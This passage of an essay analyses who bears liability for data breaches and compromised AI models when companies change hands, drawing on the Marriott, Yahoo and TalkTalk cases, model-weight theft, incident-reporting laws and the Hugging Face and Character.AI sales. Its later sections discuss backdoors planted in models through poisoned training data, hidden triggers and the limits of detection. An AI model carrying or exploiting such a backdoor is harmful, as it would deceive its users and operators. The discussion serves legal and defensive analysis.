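On 9 October 2024, Marriott settled with the FTC and a group of states, agreeing to pay the states $52 million. Perkins Coie's *FTC and State Coalition Settle Data Breach Cases with Marriott* lists the group as the District of Columbia and every state except California. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Co-Leads $52 Million Multistate Settlement with Marriott* (2024), Marriott must promptly assess the security of any company it buys and plan how to fix any weaknesses as it connects the two networks. An outside assessor must also examine Marriott's security programme every two years for 20 years.

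The FTC finalised its own order later in 2024. It requires Marriott and Starwood to run a comprehensive security programme and to keep personal information only as long as reasonably necessary. Marriott must also restore stolen loyalty points. The order lasts 20 years, according to NYU's *FTC’s Consent Order Against Marriott* (2025).

The FTC brought its case against both companies. Starwood still existed as a subsidiary, so it could answer for its conduct before the sale. The FTC alleged that Marriott had controlled Starwood's network and been responsible for its security since the sale closed, but did not claim that Marriott had been responsible in 2014.

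The case also shows why proving that an intrusion began before a sale may not be enough to divide the cost between the two owners. They would also need to know which records the intruders copied before the sale on 23 September 2016 and which they copied afterwards. The FTC alleged that poor logging had prevented the companies from determining what the intruders took.

Marriott probably had nobody to pass the cost to anyway. Starwood was publicly traded, so the sellers were its many shareholders, and shareholders of listed companies rarely give warranties that last beyond closing. Even an ordinary indemnity from a single seller might not have helped. An 18-month indemnity would have expired in March 2018, before anyone noticed the intruders. A two-year indemnity would have expired 16 days after the alert, before Marriott learned that personal data was involved.

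### Yahoo and Verizon

The timing was better for Verizon, the US telecoms company, when it bought Yahoo's internet business. It agreed a price of about $4.83 billion on 23 July 2016. Yahoo disclosed one large data breach on 22 September and another on 14 December, before the sale closed, so Verizon could renegotiate the price instead of trying to recover money later.

Its chief executive first suggested cutting the price by as much as $925 million, according to Fortune (2017), but Yahoo's board refused. On 20 February 2017 the two sides agreed to cut it by $350 million, about 7%, to $4,475,800,000.

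They also changed who would pay for the breaches. The sale combined features of a share purchase and an asset purchase. Yahoo was to move its business into a subsidiary, whose shares Verizon would buy, while Yahoo kept its investments in Asian companies. Under the original contract, the subsidiary would have taken on the liabilities from the breaches, so Verizon would have inherited them. The amended contract, which Yahoo (2017) published in a regulatory filing, left the liabilities with Yahoo but required Verizon to reimburse half of some of them.

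The amended terms used several dates:

| Question | Rule in the amended contract |
|---|---|
| Which breaches are covered? | Those already disclosed, and any others up to 20 February 2017, "known or unknown", if the same attackers were behind them |
| Who pays a fine or settlement whose amount became final before closing? | Yahoo pays all of it |
| Who pays one that became final later? | Yahoo and Verizon pay half each |
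| How long could Verizon claim that Yahoo had neglected the breaches before closing? | Six months after closing |

Investigators who found another old breach would therefore have had to date it and identify the attacker. These special terms would not apply to a 2015 breach by attackers unconnected to the disclosed breaches, but anyone working for the government that Yahoo blamed for those breaches would count as connected.

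How the parties divided a fine or settlement depended on when the amount became final, regardless of when the breach occurred, when anyone discovered it or when a customer claimed. Yahoo would have paid all of a $100 million settlement that became final the day before closing, but if it had become final the day after, Yahoo and Verizon would have paid $50 million each. Verizon and Yahoo said in a joint announcement that this equal split excluded the costs of shareholder lawsuits and investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which would remain with Yahoo. Verizon's business had to bear any loss of users or revenue.

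In return for these terms, Verizon gave up nearly all other claims against Yahoo over the breaches, including claims of fraud. The two companies acknowledged that Verizon didn't know what Yahoo's staff had known at the signing of the original contract, and they agreed that the release would hold even if damaging facts came out later. Verizon kept a limited right to abandon the purchase before closing if a further breach did serious enough harm to the business.

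In April 2018, the SEC (2018) announced a $35 million penalty against the seller, Yahoo, by then renamed Altaba. The SEC found that Yahoo's security team had learned of a December 2014 intrusion within days, but that the company had failed to disclose it to investors. A buyer that had not given a release could have used such evidence to argue that the seller had known its warranty was false. The penalty was for Yahoo's later failure to tell investors, so it did not depend only on the date of the intrusion.

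Verizon's contract also barred Yahoo from winding itself up within five years of closing unless it first made acceptable arrangements for the breach liabilities, so that someone would be there to pay them. It required a six-year tail on the insurance for directors and managers, covering claims about anything that happened up to closing, with Verizon paying half the premium, up to $5 million. The policy shows how a tail can cover a late claim about an old event, although it was not cyber insurance.

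### TalkTalk and Tiscali

TalkTalk, a British telecoms company, bought the UK business of its rival Tiscali in 2009. Between 15 and 21 October 2015, an attacker got into a customer database that had come with the purchase. According to the ICO's *TalkTalk gets record £400,000 fine for failing to prevent October 2015 attack* (2016), the attacker accessed the data of 156,959 customers, including the bank details of 15,656.

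The attacker got in through three old Tiscali web pages using SQL injection, which means entering database commands where a website expects ordinary input. TalkTalk had never properly scanned the inherited systems and didn't know the pages existed. The database software also had a bug that let the attacker get round access restrictions. According to the ICO's investigation timeline, *TalkTalk cyber attack*, a fix had been available for more than three and a half years. This suggests it came out around early 2012 or somewhat earlier, so Tiscali's former owners could hardly have installed it before the sale.

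Before the October attack, someone had carried out a successful SQL injection attack on the same pages on 17 July 2015, and there was another attack on 2 and 3 September. TalkTalk missed both because it wasn't monitoring the pages. The earliest known compromise, in July, came about six years after the purchase, so as far as anyone knows, the pages were vulnerable when TalkTalk acquired them but had not yet been compromised.

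The ICO fined TalkTalk £400,000 after concluding that it should have known about the old Tiscali pages. The legal maximum at the time was £500,000, and TalkTalk paid £320,000 because it settled early. If the sale contract had included a warranty that the systems were secure, TalkTalk might have argued that the warranty was false in 2009. But an ordinary six-year limitation period would have ended during 2015, possibly before anyone noticed the attacks.

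### The argument that the seller is responsible

The argument "the breach began before closing, so the seller is responsible" depends on five premises, of which only one is usually stated. The three cases support some of them and contradict others:

| Premise | Starwood and Marriott | Yahoo and Verizon | TalkTalk and Tiscali |
|---|---|---|---|
| The breach began before closing | True, by almost 26 months | True | False on the known evidence |
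| The claim depends on when the breach began | False for the UK fine | Partly true, since other dates also mattered | False, since the fine was for poor security in 2015 |
| The seller is liable, not just the company it sold | False for the authorities' claims | True for part of the cost, because the contract made it so | False for the UK fine |
| The buyer can still claim | Doubtful, with no single seller to pursue | True within the agreed terms | Doubtful after six years |
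| The buyer has no responsibility of its own | False after closing | Hardly tested, because the breaches emerged earlier | False |

People most often overlook the difference between the seller and the company it sold. Starwood was responsible in 2014, and Marriott had to deal with the consequences in 2018 because it had bought Starwood. An early date helps a buyer pass the cost back only if a contract or legal rule makes the former owners pay.

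The seller and the buyer can both be responsible for the same intrusion. The seller may owe money for failing to prevent it, and the buyer may owe a separate fine for failing to notice it during the next two years. Proof that the intrusion began before the sale supports the claim against the seller, but it can also hurt the buyer by showing how long the intruder remained after the buyer took control.

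It seems right for regulators to hold the current owner to its duties from the day it takes control, because only the buyer can remove an intruder after closing, and customers have no say in how the two companies divide the cost. There is also a good case for holding sellers responsible more often. Only the seller could have kept the intruder out before the sale, and a seller that expects to owe nothing after closing has little reason to search for intruders. A warranty limited to the seller's knowledge discourages searching further, because a search could turn up something the seller must then disclose. The contract should therefore probably let the buyer recover losses from a compromise that began before closing. For undetected compromises, this requires a warranty or indemnity that doesn't depend on what the seller knew.

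A narrower version of the argument works. If the intruder first got in before closing, the seller promised to reimburse losses from any such intrusion, and the buyer claimed before the promise expired, the seller must reimburse the buyer. Even then, the seller can often object to paying for losses the buyer could reasonably have avoided, such as those from leaving a server running for months after a clear warning.

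### When the dating interval spans the closing date

The buyer normally has the burden of proof in a claim against the seller. If the buyer sues over a warranty that no breach had happened, it must show that one probably had happened by the time the seller gave the warranty. The seller doesn't have to prove that the intruder arrived later.

In the earlier example, the intrusion began between 10 February and 3 August, and the company changed owners on 15 July. Of the 174 days in that interval, 155 are before the sale, but a judge may not accept a count of days as proof. One reliable trace from June would be stronger evidence that the intrusion began before the sale.

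The buyer's position may be different when it claims on its own insurance. A policyholder generally has to prove that a loss is covered, while the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. If the policy covers only incidents that began after 15 July, the buyer must show that this one did, but if it covers incidents generally and excludes those that began before 15 July, the insurer must show that this one began before then. The same evidence could therefore lead to opposite results under the two wordings.

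With the first kind of policy, a buyer could lose its claims against both the seller and the insurer, because it couldn't prove that the intruder came before the sale, as the first claim requires, or after it, as the second requires. Both decisions would be legally correct, even though the intruder must have come either before or after the sale.

A regulator can often act without knowing when a compromise began. The ICO had to show that Marriott's security was inadequate from 25 May 2018, which didn't require knowing the day the intruders arrived. Uncertainty about the start date therefore helps a current owner facing a regulator much less than it helps a former owner facing the buyer.

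The parties can change the burden of proof in the contract, for example by agreeing that any intrusion found within a year of closing counts as having begun before closing unless the seller shows otherwise. In return, sellers would probably ask for a lower cap on their liability, since they would be taking on the risk of missing records. They would also want access to the buyer's systems, because the buyer holds most of the evidence after closing. If either side destroys records it has a duty to keep, a court may assume the records would have hurt that side's case.

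It would be cheaper to copy the logs on the day of closing and give a copy to each side, or to someone independent. In the invented case, 90 days of logs saved on 15 June would go back to 17 March. They would miss the intruder's first login on 3 March but include the intruder's access to the training files on 20 March and the edit in April. Without that copy, all of those entries would have expired before the engineer found the backdoor.

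## Who is responsible when a compromised model changes hands

Logs saved at closing can show which owner was in charge when an intruder arrived. But a compromised model may cause harm much later, to people who had nothing to do with the company at the time. For example, a backdoor planted in March can stay inactive until October and then harm a customer who had no contact with the laboratory before September. The Starwood intruders, by contrast, could expose only guests already in the hotel group's database.

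Copies make this worse. In the invented case, the buyer released the model in July. Suppose 200 firms downloaded it and 50 fine-tuned their copies. In December the buyer can replace the file on its own server, but not the 200 downloaded copies. If it publishes the compromised file's hash, the 150 firms with unchanged copies can use it to identify them. The 50 fine-tuned copies have different hashes and may still contain the backdoor, so their owners would need to know which model theirs was built from.

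Stolen weights are even harder to deal with, because a company can't recall a stolen model the way it can cancel a stolen password. If the theft happened before the sale, the buyer paid for exclusive use of a model that someone else already had. If the seller kept a copy, a stolen copy that turns up later could have come from either company's servers.

Deleting bad training data doesn't repair a model already trained on it. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, makes this point about private conversations and describes how US regulators have dealt with it. The FTC ordered WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy any models built with children's data from the Kurbo programme, and ordered the photo company Everalbum to destroy models built with its users' biometric data. These companies had collected the data themselves, with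 no intruder involved, but a similar order after a sale would destroy part of what the buyer had paid for.

### Four separate faults

People who ask who is responsible for a compromised model may have any of four faults in mind, and each depends on a different date:

| Fault | Who can commit it | Date that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Letting the intruder in | Whoever ran the system then | Initial access |
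| Failing to find the compromise | Each owner, for its own period | When a reasonable search would have found it |
| Selling without disclosure | The seller | When the seller learned of it, compared with signing and closing |
| Using the model after a warning | Whoever runs the model then | When the warning arrived |

A break-in doesn't prove that anyone was careless. It probably indicates poor security if the intruder used a password that an employee had reused, but it may not if the intruder used a flaw that nobody knew about.

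Each owner is responsible for failing to find a compromise during its own period of ownership, but a new owner needs time to look. If a proper search of the laboratory's systems takes six weeks, a buyer that took over on 15 June could hardly be at fault before the end of July. The buyer is also not at fault for missing a compromise that a reasonable search would have missed, which is a serious possibility when a backdoor's trigger is unknown.

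For non-disclosure, the date the compromise began only sets the earliest date the seller could have known about it. The buyer needs evidence that the seller did know, such as an April email in which an engineer reports strange edits to the training file. If the engineer instead sent that email on 10 June, the seller's statements were honest when the parties signed on 20 May, but not if the seller repeated them at closing.

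Warnings are usually the easiest events to date. Suppose a customer emails the buyer on 20 October with the odd string and the insecure code the model produced. An engineer could reproduce the problem in minutes. If the buyer still keeps the model running until December, we can see what the buyer did wrong without knowing when the backdoor was planted. A vaguer complaint, such as that the code "seems worse lately", would justify an investigation but probably not an immediate shutdown.

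### The laboratory sold in June

Now suppose that only the date of the backdoor changes, and everything after the sale, including the customer's email, stays the same. "Seller" here means the laboratory under its former owners. Those owners may owe nothing themselves unless they promised to pay.

| Fault | Planted in March | Planted in August | No date can be established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting the intruder in | Seller | Buyer, if the intruder first got in after closing | Nobody, on the evidence |
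| Failing to find it | Seller until 15 June, then buyer | Buyer | Buyer, at least from October |
| Selling without disclosure | Seller, if it knew | Nobody | Nobody, unless other evidence shows that the seller knew |
| Using it after the warning | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer |

A March date helps the buyer with only part of the losses. Suppose the insecure code cost customers £300,000 before 20 October and £700,000 afterwards. The seller may have to cover the £300,000, but probably not the £700,000, because the buyer could have avoided those later losses by switching the model off.

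The August case is less simple than the table shows. The intruder may have got in during March, created a hidden account and returned after the sale to plant the backdoor. In that case the seller let the intruder in, although the model it sold was clean, and the buyer had about two months to find the account. If the seller knew about the account and kept quiet, it also sold without disclosure, even though the backdoor did not exist yet. Or the intruder may have first got in during August, using a password that had been weak since January. The seller would then have left the weakness and the buyer would have failed to fix it, much as TalkTalk failed to fix the old web pages it took over from Tiscali.

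If the backdoor can't be dated, the harm in October proves that it existed while the buyer had the model, but nothing proves that it existed while the seller had it. The only faults anyone can prove are therefore the buyer's, even if the seller was much more careless.

### Intrusion, harm or inspection

Whether that result is fair depends on why anyone should be responsible for an old compromise. One answer is that responsibility should stay with whoever controlled the systems when the intruder got in, because nobody else could have prevented the break-in. This rule also treats equally careless sellers equally, whether somebody happens to trigger the backdoor and first cause harm in May or in October.

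But assigning responsibility this way requires a date for the compromise, and the company that would have to pay decides how long to keep the logs that could establish it. A laboratory that deletes its logs after 30 days would be harder to hold responsible than a more careful one that keeps them for two years. The legal duty to keep evidence usually begins only when a dispute is foreseeable, and by then the company may have innocently deleted the logs of an undetected intrusion.

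It is much easier to prove who controlled a model when the harm occurred than who controlled it when it was compromised. A customer who suffers a loss in October can find out who was running the model in October, and it seems unfair to make the customer reconstruct what happened on a server in March. The current owner can also switch the model off, and could have asked for a lower price or an indemnity before buying it.

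Assigning liability to whoever controls the model when harm occurs works well while one company runs it, but badly once copies spread. A small clinic running a downloaded copy would be liable, even though it has neither the training data nor the skills to search for a backdoor. If the weights were stolen, the thief would be liable, but victims may never identify the thief, and the company that left the weights unprotected would owe nothing.

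The third view bases responsibility on who could have found the problem. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made a case for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a hidden backdoor, that is often the party with the best chance to inspect the model. Before the sale closes, this is usually the seller, which has the training data, the old checkpoints and the people who built the model. Afterwards it is the buyer, if the seller handed these over. This view is attractive because it doesn't require knowing when the compromise began. It also gives a seller a reason to hand over good records, because doing so shifts responsibility for later searches to the buyer.

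Judging a buyer only by the material it had can reward ignorance. A buyer might refuse the training data so that nobody could blame it for not searching them. Courts could reduce this problem by also considering what the buyer could reasonably have obtained. They would still have to judge how much an inspection would have achieved, and some backdoors would escape any practical examination. Hindsight makes that judgment difficult, because typing the trigger string into the model looks like an obvious test once the string is known, even though only the intruder knew it before then.

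It seems best to use the three views for different claims. Customers should be able to claim from the company that was running the model when it harmed them. That company should be able to recover from the seller if it can show that the intruder got in before the sale. When nobody can date the intrusion, it is reasonable to divide the loss according to each party's ability to inspect and to preserve records. The seller should bear more of the loss if it promised to keep its logs and didn't, and the buyer should bear more if it wiped the old servers in August without copying them. This would sometimes make the wrong party pay, but it would give both sides a reason to keep the evidence. Current law doesn't generally divide losses this way, so the parties would have to write it into the sale contract.

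### When companies must report stolen or altered weights

AI laws now require some developers to tell a government about serious incidents. These rules protect the public and don't cover who compensates whom. The deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that discovers a March theft in December can still report it on time. Most of the duties apply only to the largest models, so the small laboratory in the invented case would probably have none.

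The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". It presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Copying a weights file or planting a backdoor that nobody has used yet does not by itself cause any of these results.

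Developers can use the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter agree to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days of becoming aware of it. The Code doesn't specifically mention altered weights, but an intruder who gains enough access to change them has presumably caused a serious breach.

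The Code also calls for the start and end dates of the incident, or the best approximations if the exact dates are unclear, so a dating interval would be acceptable. Developers must update the report at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and they can correct the dates in these updates.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of model weights, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. A separate category covers harm from catastrophic risks. Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date of the incident.

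Suppose a developer discovers in April that someone has stolen its weights, and learns in November that the thief has used them to injure people. Under this wording, the developer seems to have had nothing to report in April, and the 15 days would presumably run from November.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended version closely follows California's law, including the rule that an incident involving weights must cause death or injury to count, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it.

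Here is how the rules would apply to a large developer that discovers on 1 December that someone stole its weights in March, treating the New York law as if it were already in force:

| Rule | If nobody has been hurt | If the developer also learns that day of a resulting injury |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably no report | Report without undue delay, if the injury is serious |
| EU Code of Practice | First report by 6 December | First report by 6 December |
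| California's SB 53 | No report | Report by 16 December |
| New York's RAISE Act | No report | Report by 4 December |

These deadlines would be the same if the theft had happened in July instead. An older date matters if it shows that the developer knew sooner. In a share sale, the buyer acquires the same company that missed the deadline, so a buyer who owns it in December may find that it still owes a report that was due in April.

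#### Companies that modify or buy a model

In the EU, a company that changes someone else's model can also take on a developer's duties. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest treating the company as the provider of a general-purpose model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴. For models without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, for example documenting the data it added.

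Computing power is a poor guide to whether a change is dangerous. Training the largest model in that experiment on the 250 poisoned documents described earlier would take roughly 1/200,000 of the computing power set by the Commission's threshold. A company that unknowingly fine-tuned a model on poisoned data could therefore pass on a backdoor without becoming the model's provider.

Liability to injured people follows a different rule. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A company counts as a product's manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others. The directive sets no computing-power threshold for modifications, so a small change that made a model unsafe could be enough.

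SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model using enough computing power to meet the law's threshold. Lightly fine-tuning another company's model doesn't meet that definition, and apparently neither does buying the finished weights. The company that trained the model still exists after a share sale and keeps its duties. But in an asset sale, the weights might go to a buyer that isn't a frontier developer because it has never trained a large model.

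The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 treated anyone who received full intellectual property rights in a model as its developer, if the seller kept none of those rights. Lawmakers have since rewritten the Act's definitions to resemble California's, so the older wording isn't a reliable guide for buyers.

### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Two transfers announced in 2026 show how differently these questions can arise. Nothing public suggests that either involves a hidden compromise.

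In September, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000 and said Hugging Face would remain an open platform. National CIO Review's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 Billion* reports that about $11.9 billion will go to Hugging Face's stockholders and up to $1 billion to share awards for employees who stay, and that the deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. Since Nvidia is buying the company itself, Hugging Face should keep its existing contracts and liabilities.

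Several months will pass between signing and closing, and what is known can change in that time. The July intrusion was public before the agreement, but the May probing, which isn't known to have led to a breach, came to light only after signing, as Claims Journal reported. A buyer should therefore ask for an updated statement on the day of closing.

Hugging Face also differs from the laboratory in the invented case because it mainly hosts other people's work. Nvidia counts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets on the platform. Buying the platform doesn't make Nvidia the developer of those models. If one of them had a backdoor, a different party could be responsible under each of the three views. The developer who uploaded the model controlled it when the intruder got in, and the firm that downloaded it controls the copy that does the harm. Hugging Face might have been able to inspect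 the model.

Current methods don't detect backdoors reliably enough to make a host responsible for every one it misses. At the 10% false-alarm rate of the purpose-built detector described earlier, scanning everything on the platform might wrongly flag about 300,000 models. A host can reasonably scan for known malware, keep accurate upload times and act on specific warnings.

### The auction of Character.AI's platform

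The chatbot company Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026 and announced the results of an auction of its assets on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the consumer platform, including the brand, the apps and the AI models, with a bid worth more than $32 million. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the buyer is a new company backed by the venture fund Octave. Disney won a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. A Delaware court still had to approve both sales. The hearing was set for 7 and 8 December, and closing was expected around 31 December.

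In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company says it wants to sell the assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. In such a sale, people with old claims generally have to seek payment from the bankrupt company and the proceeds of the sale. The buyer is still responsible for what it does after closing.

It is less certain that these terms also protect a buyer against a hidden defect. A new company bought most of General Motors' business out of bankruptcy in 2009, free of many old claims, and in 2014 began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch. In 2016, a federal appeals court in New York refused to let the sale order block claims by car owners whom the old company should have notified about the defect. It also held that the order didn't cover claims about the new company's own conduct. The Delaware court doesn't have to follow that decision,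 and a backdoor might have no identifiable victims at the time of the sale. Still, the ruling suggests that a buyer's protection can depend on what the seller knew or should have known before closing, not just on when the defect arose.

The buyer would probably have little chance of recovering money from the seller. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) describes a template contract that offered the assets "as is" and gave the buyer almost no right to complain after closing. Smirks and Pangs, then the opening bidder at $10 million, signed a separate contract on 16 November. *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (Exame, 2026) reports that Character.ai stated in that contract that it had obtained the necessary consents for its data and kept records to prove it. But *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without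 further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the promises about users' privacy end at closing. If that is still true of the final contract, a false statement about privacy might let the buyer refuse to close, but discovering it after closing would be too late. A promise about intrusions that also ended at closing would be nearly useless for a compromise that nobody had noticed by then.

Disclosure to a buyer also doesn't inform everyone the sale affects. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports that a coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the sale, partly because bidders had received information about the company's safety failures that the court had not. Similarly, the seller of a compromised model could satisfy its contract by telling the buyer about the compromise, without the model's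 users learning of it.

The contract terms about records would be the most useful to anyone who later had to date a compromise. Exame lists model parameters, training datasets and unprocessed data among the assets in the November contract. Jones adds that the company told the buyer it had records showing, in material respects, where the transferred training data for each model came from. Jones wants the court to review these records before it allows the models to be transferred. Reviewing them then would help with dating as well as privacy, because it is easier to establish where data came from while the people who collected it still work for the seller.

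Even complete records from the seller might not cover a model's whole history. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reported in 2025 that Character.AI had stopped developing its own models and was relying on open ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others. An investigator tracing odd behaviour in a model built on an open one might have to compare it with the original developer's release.

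The announced terms also exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. There are strong privacy reasons for this, but the models may have learned from some of those users' conversations before the sale. If the old company then deletes the conversations, nobody can check whether they caused a strange behaviour, although keeping the files' hashes and arrival dates would preserve some of their history.
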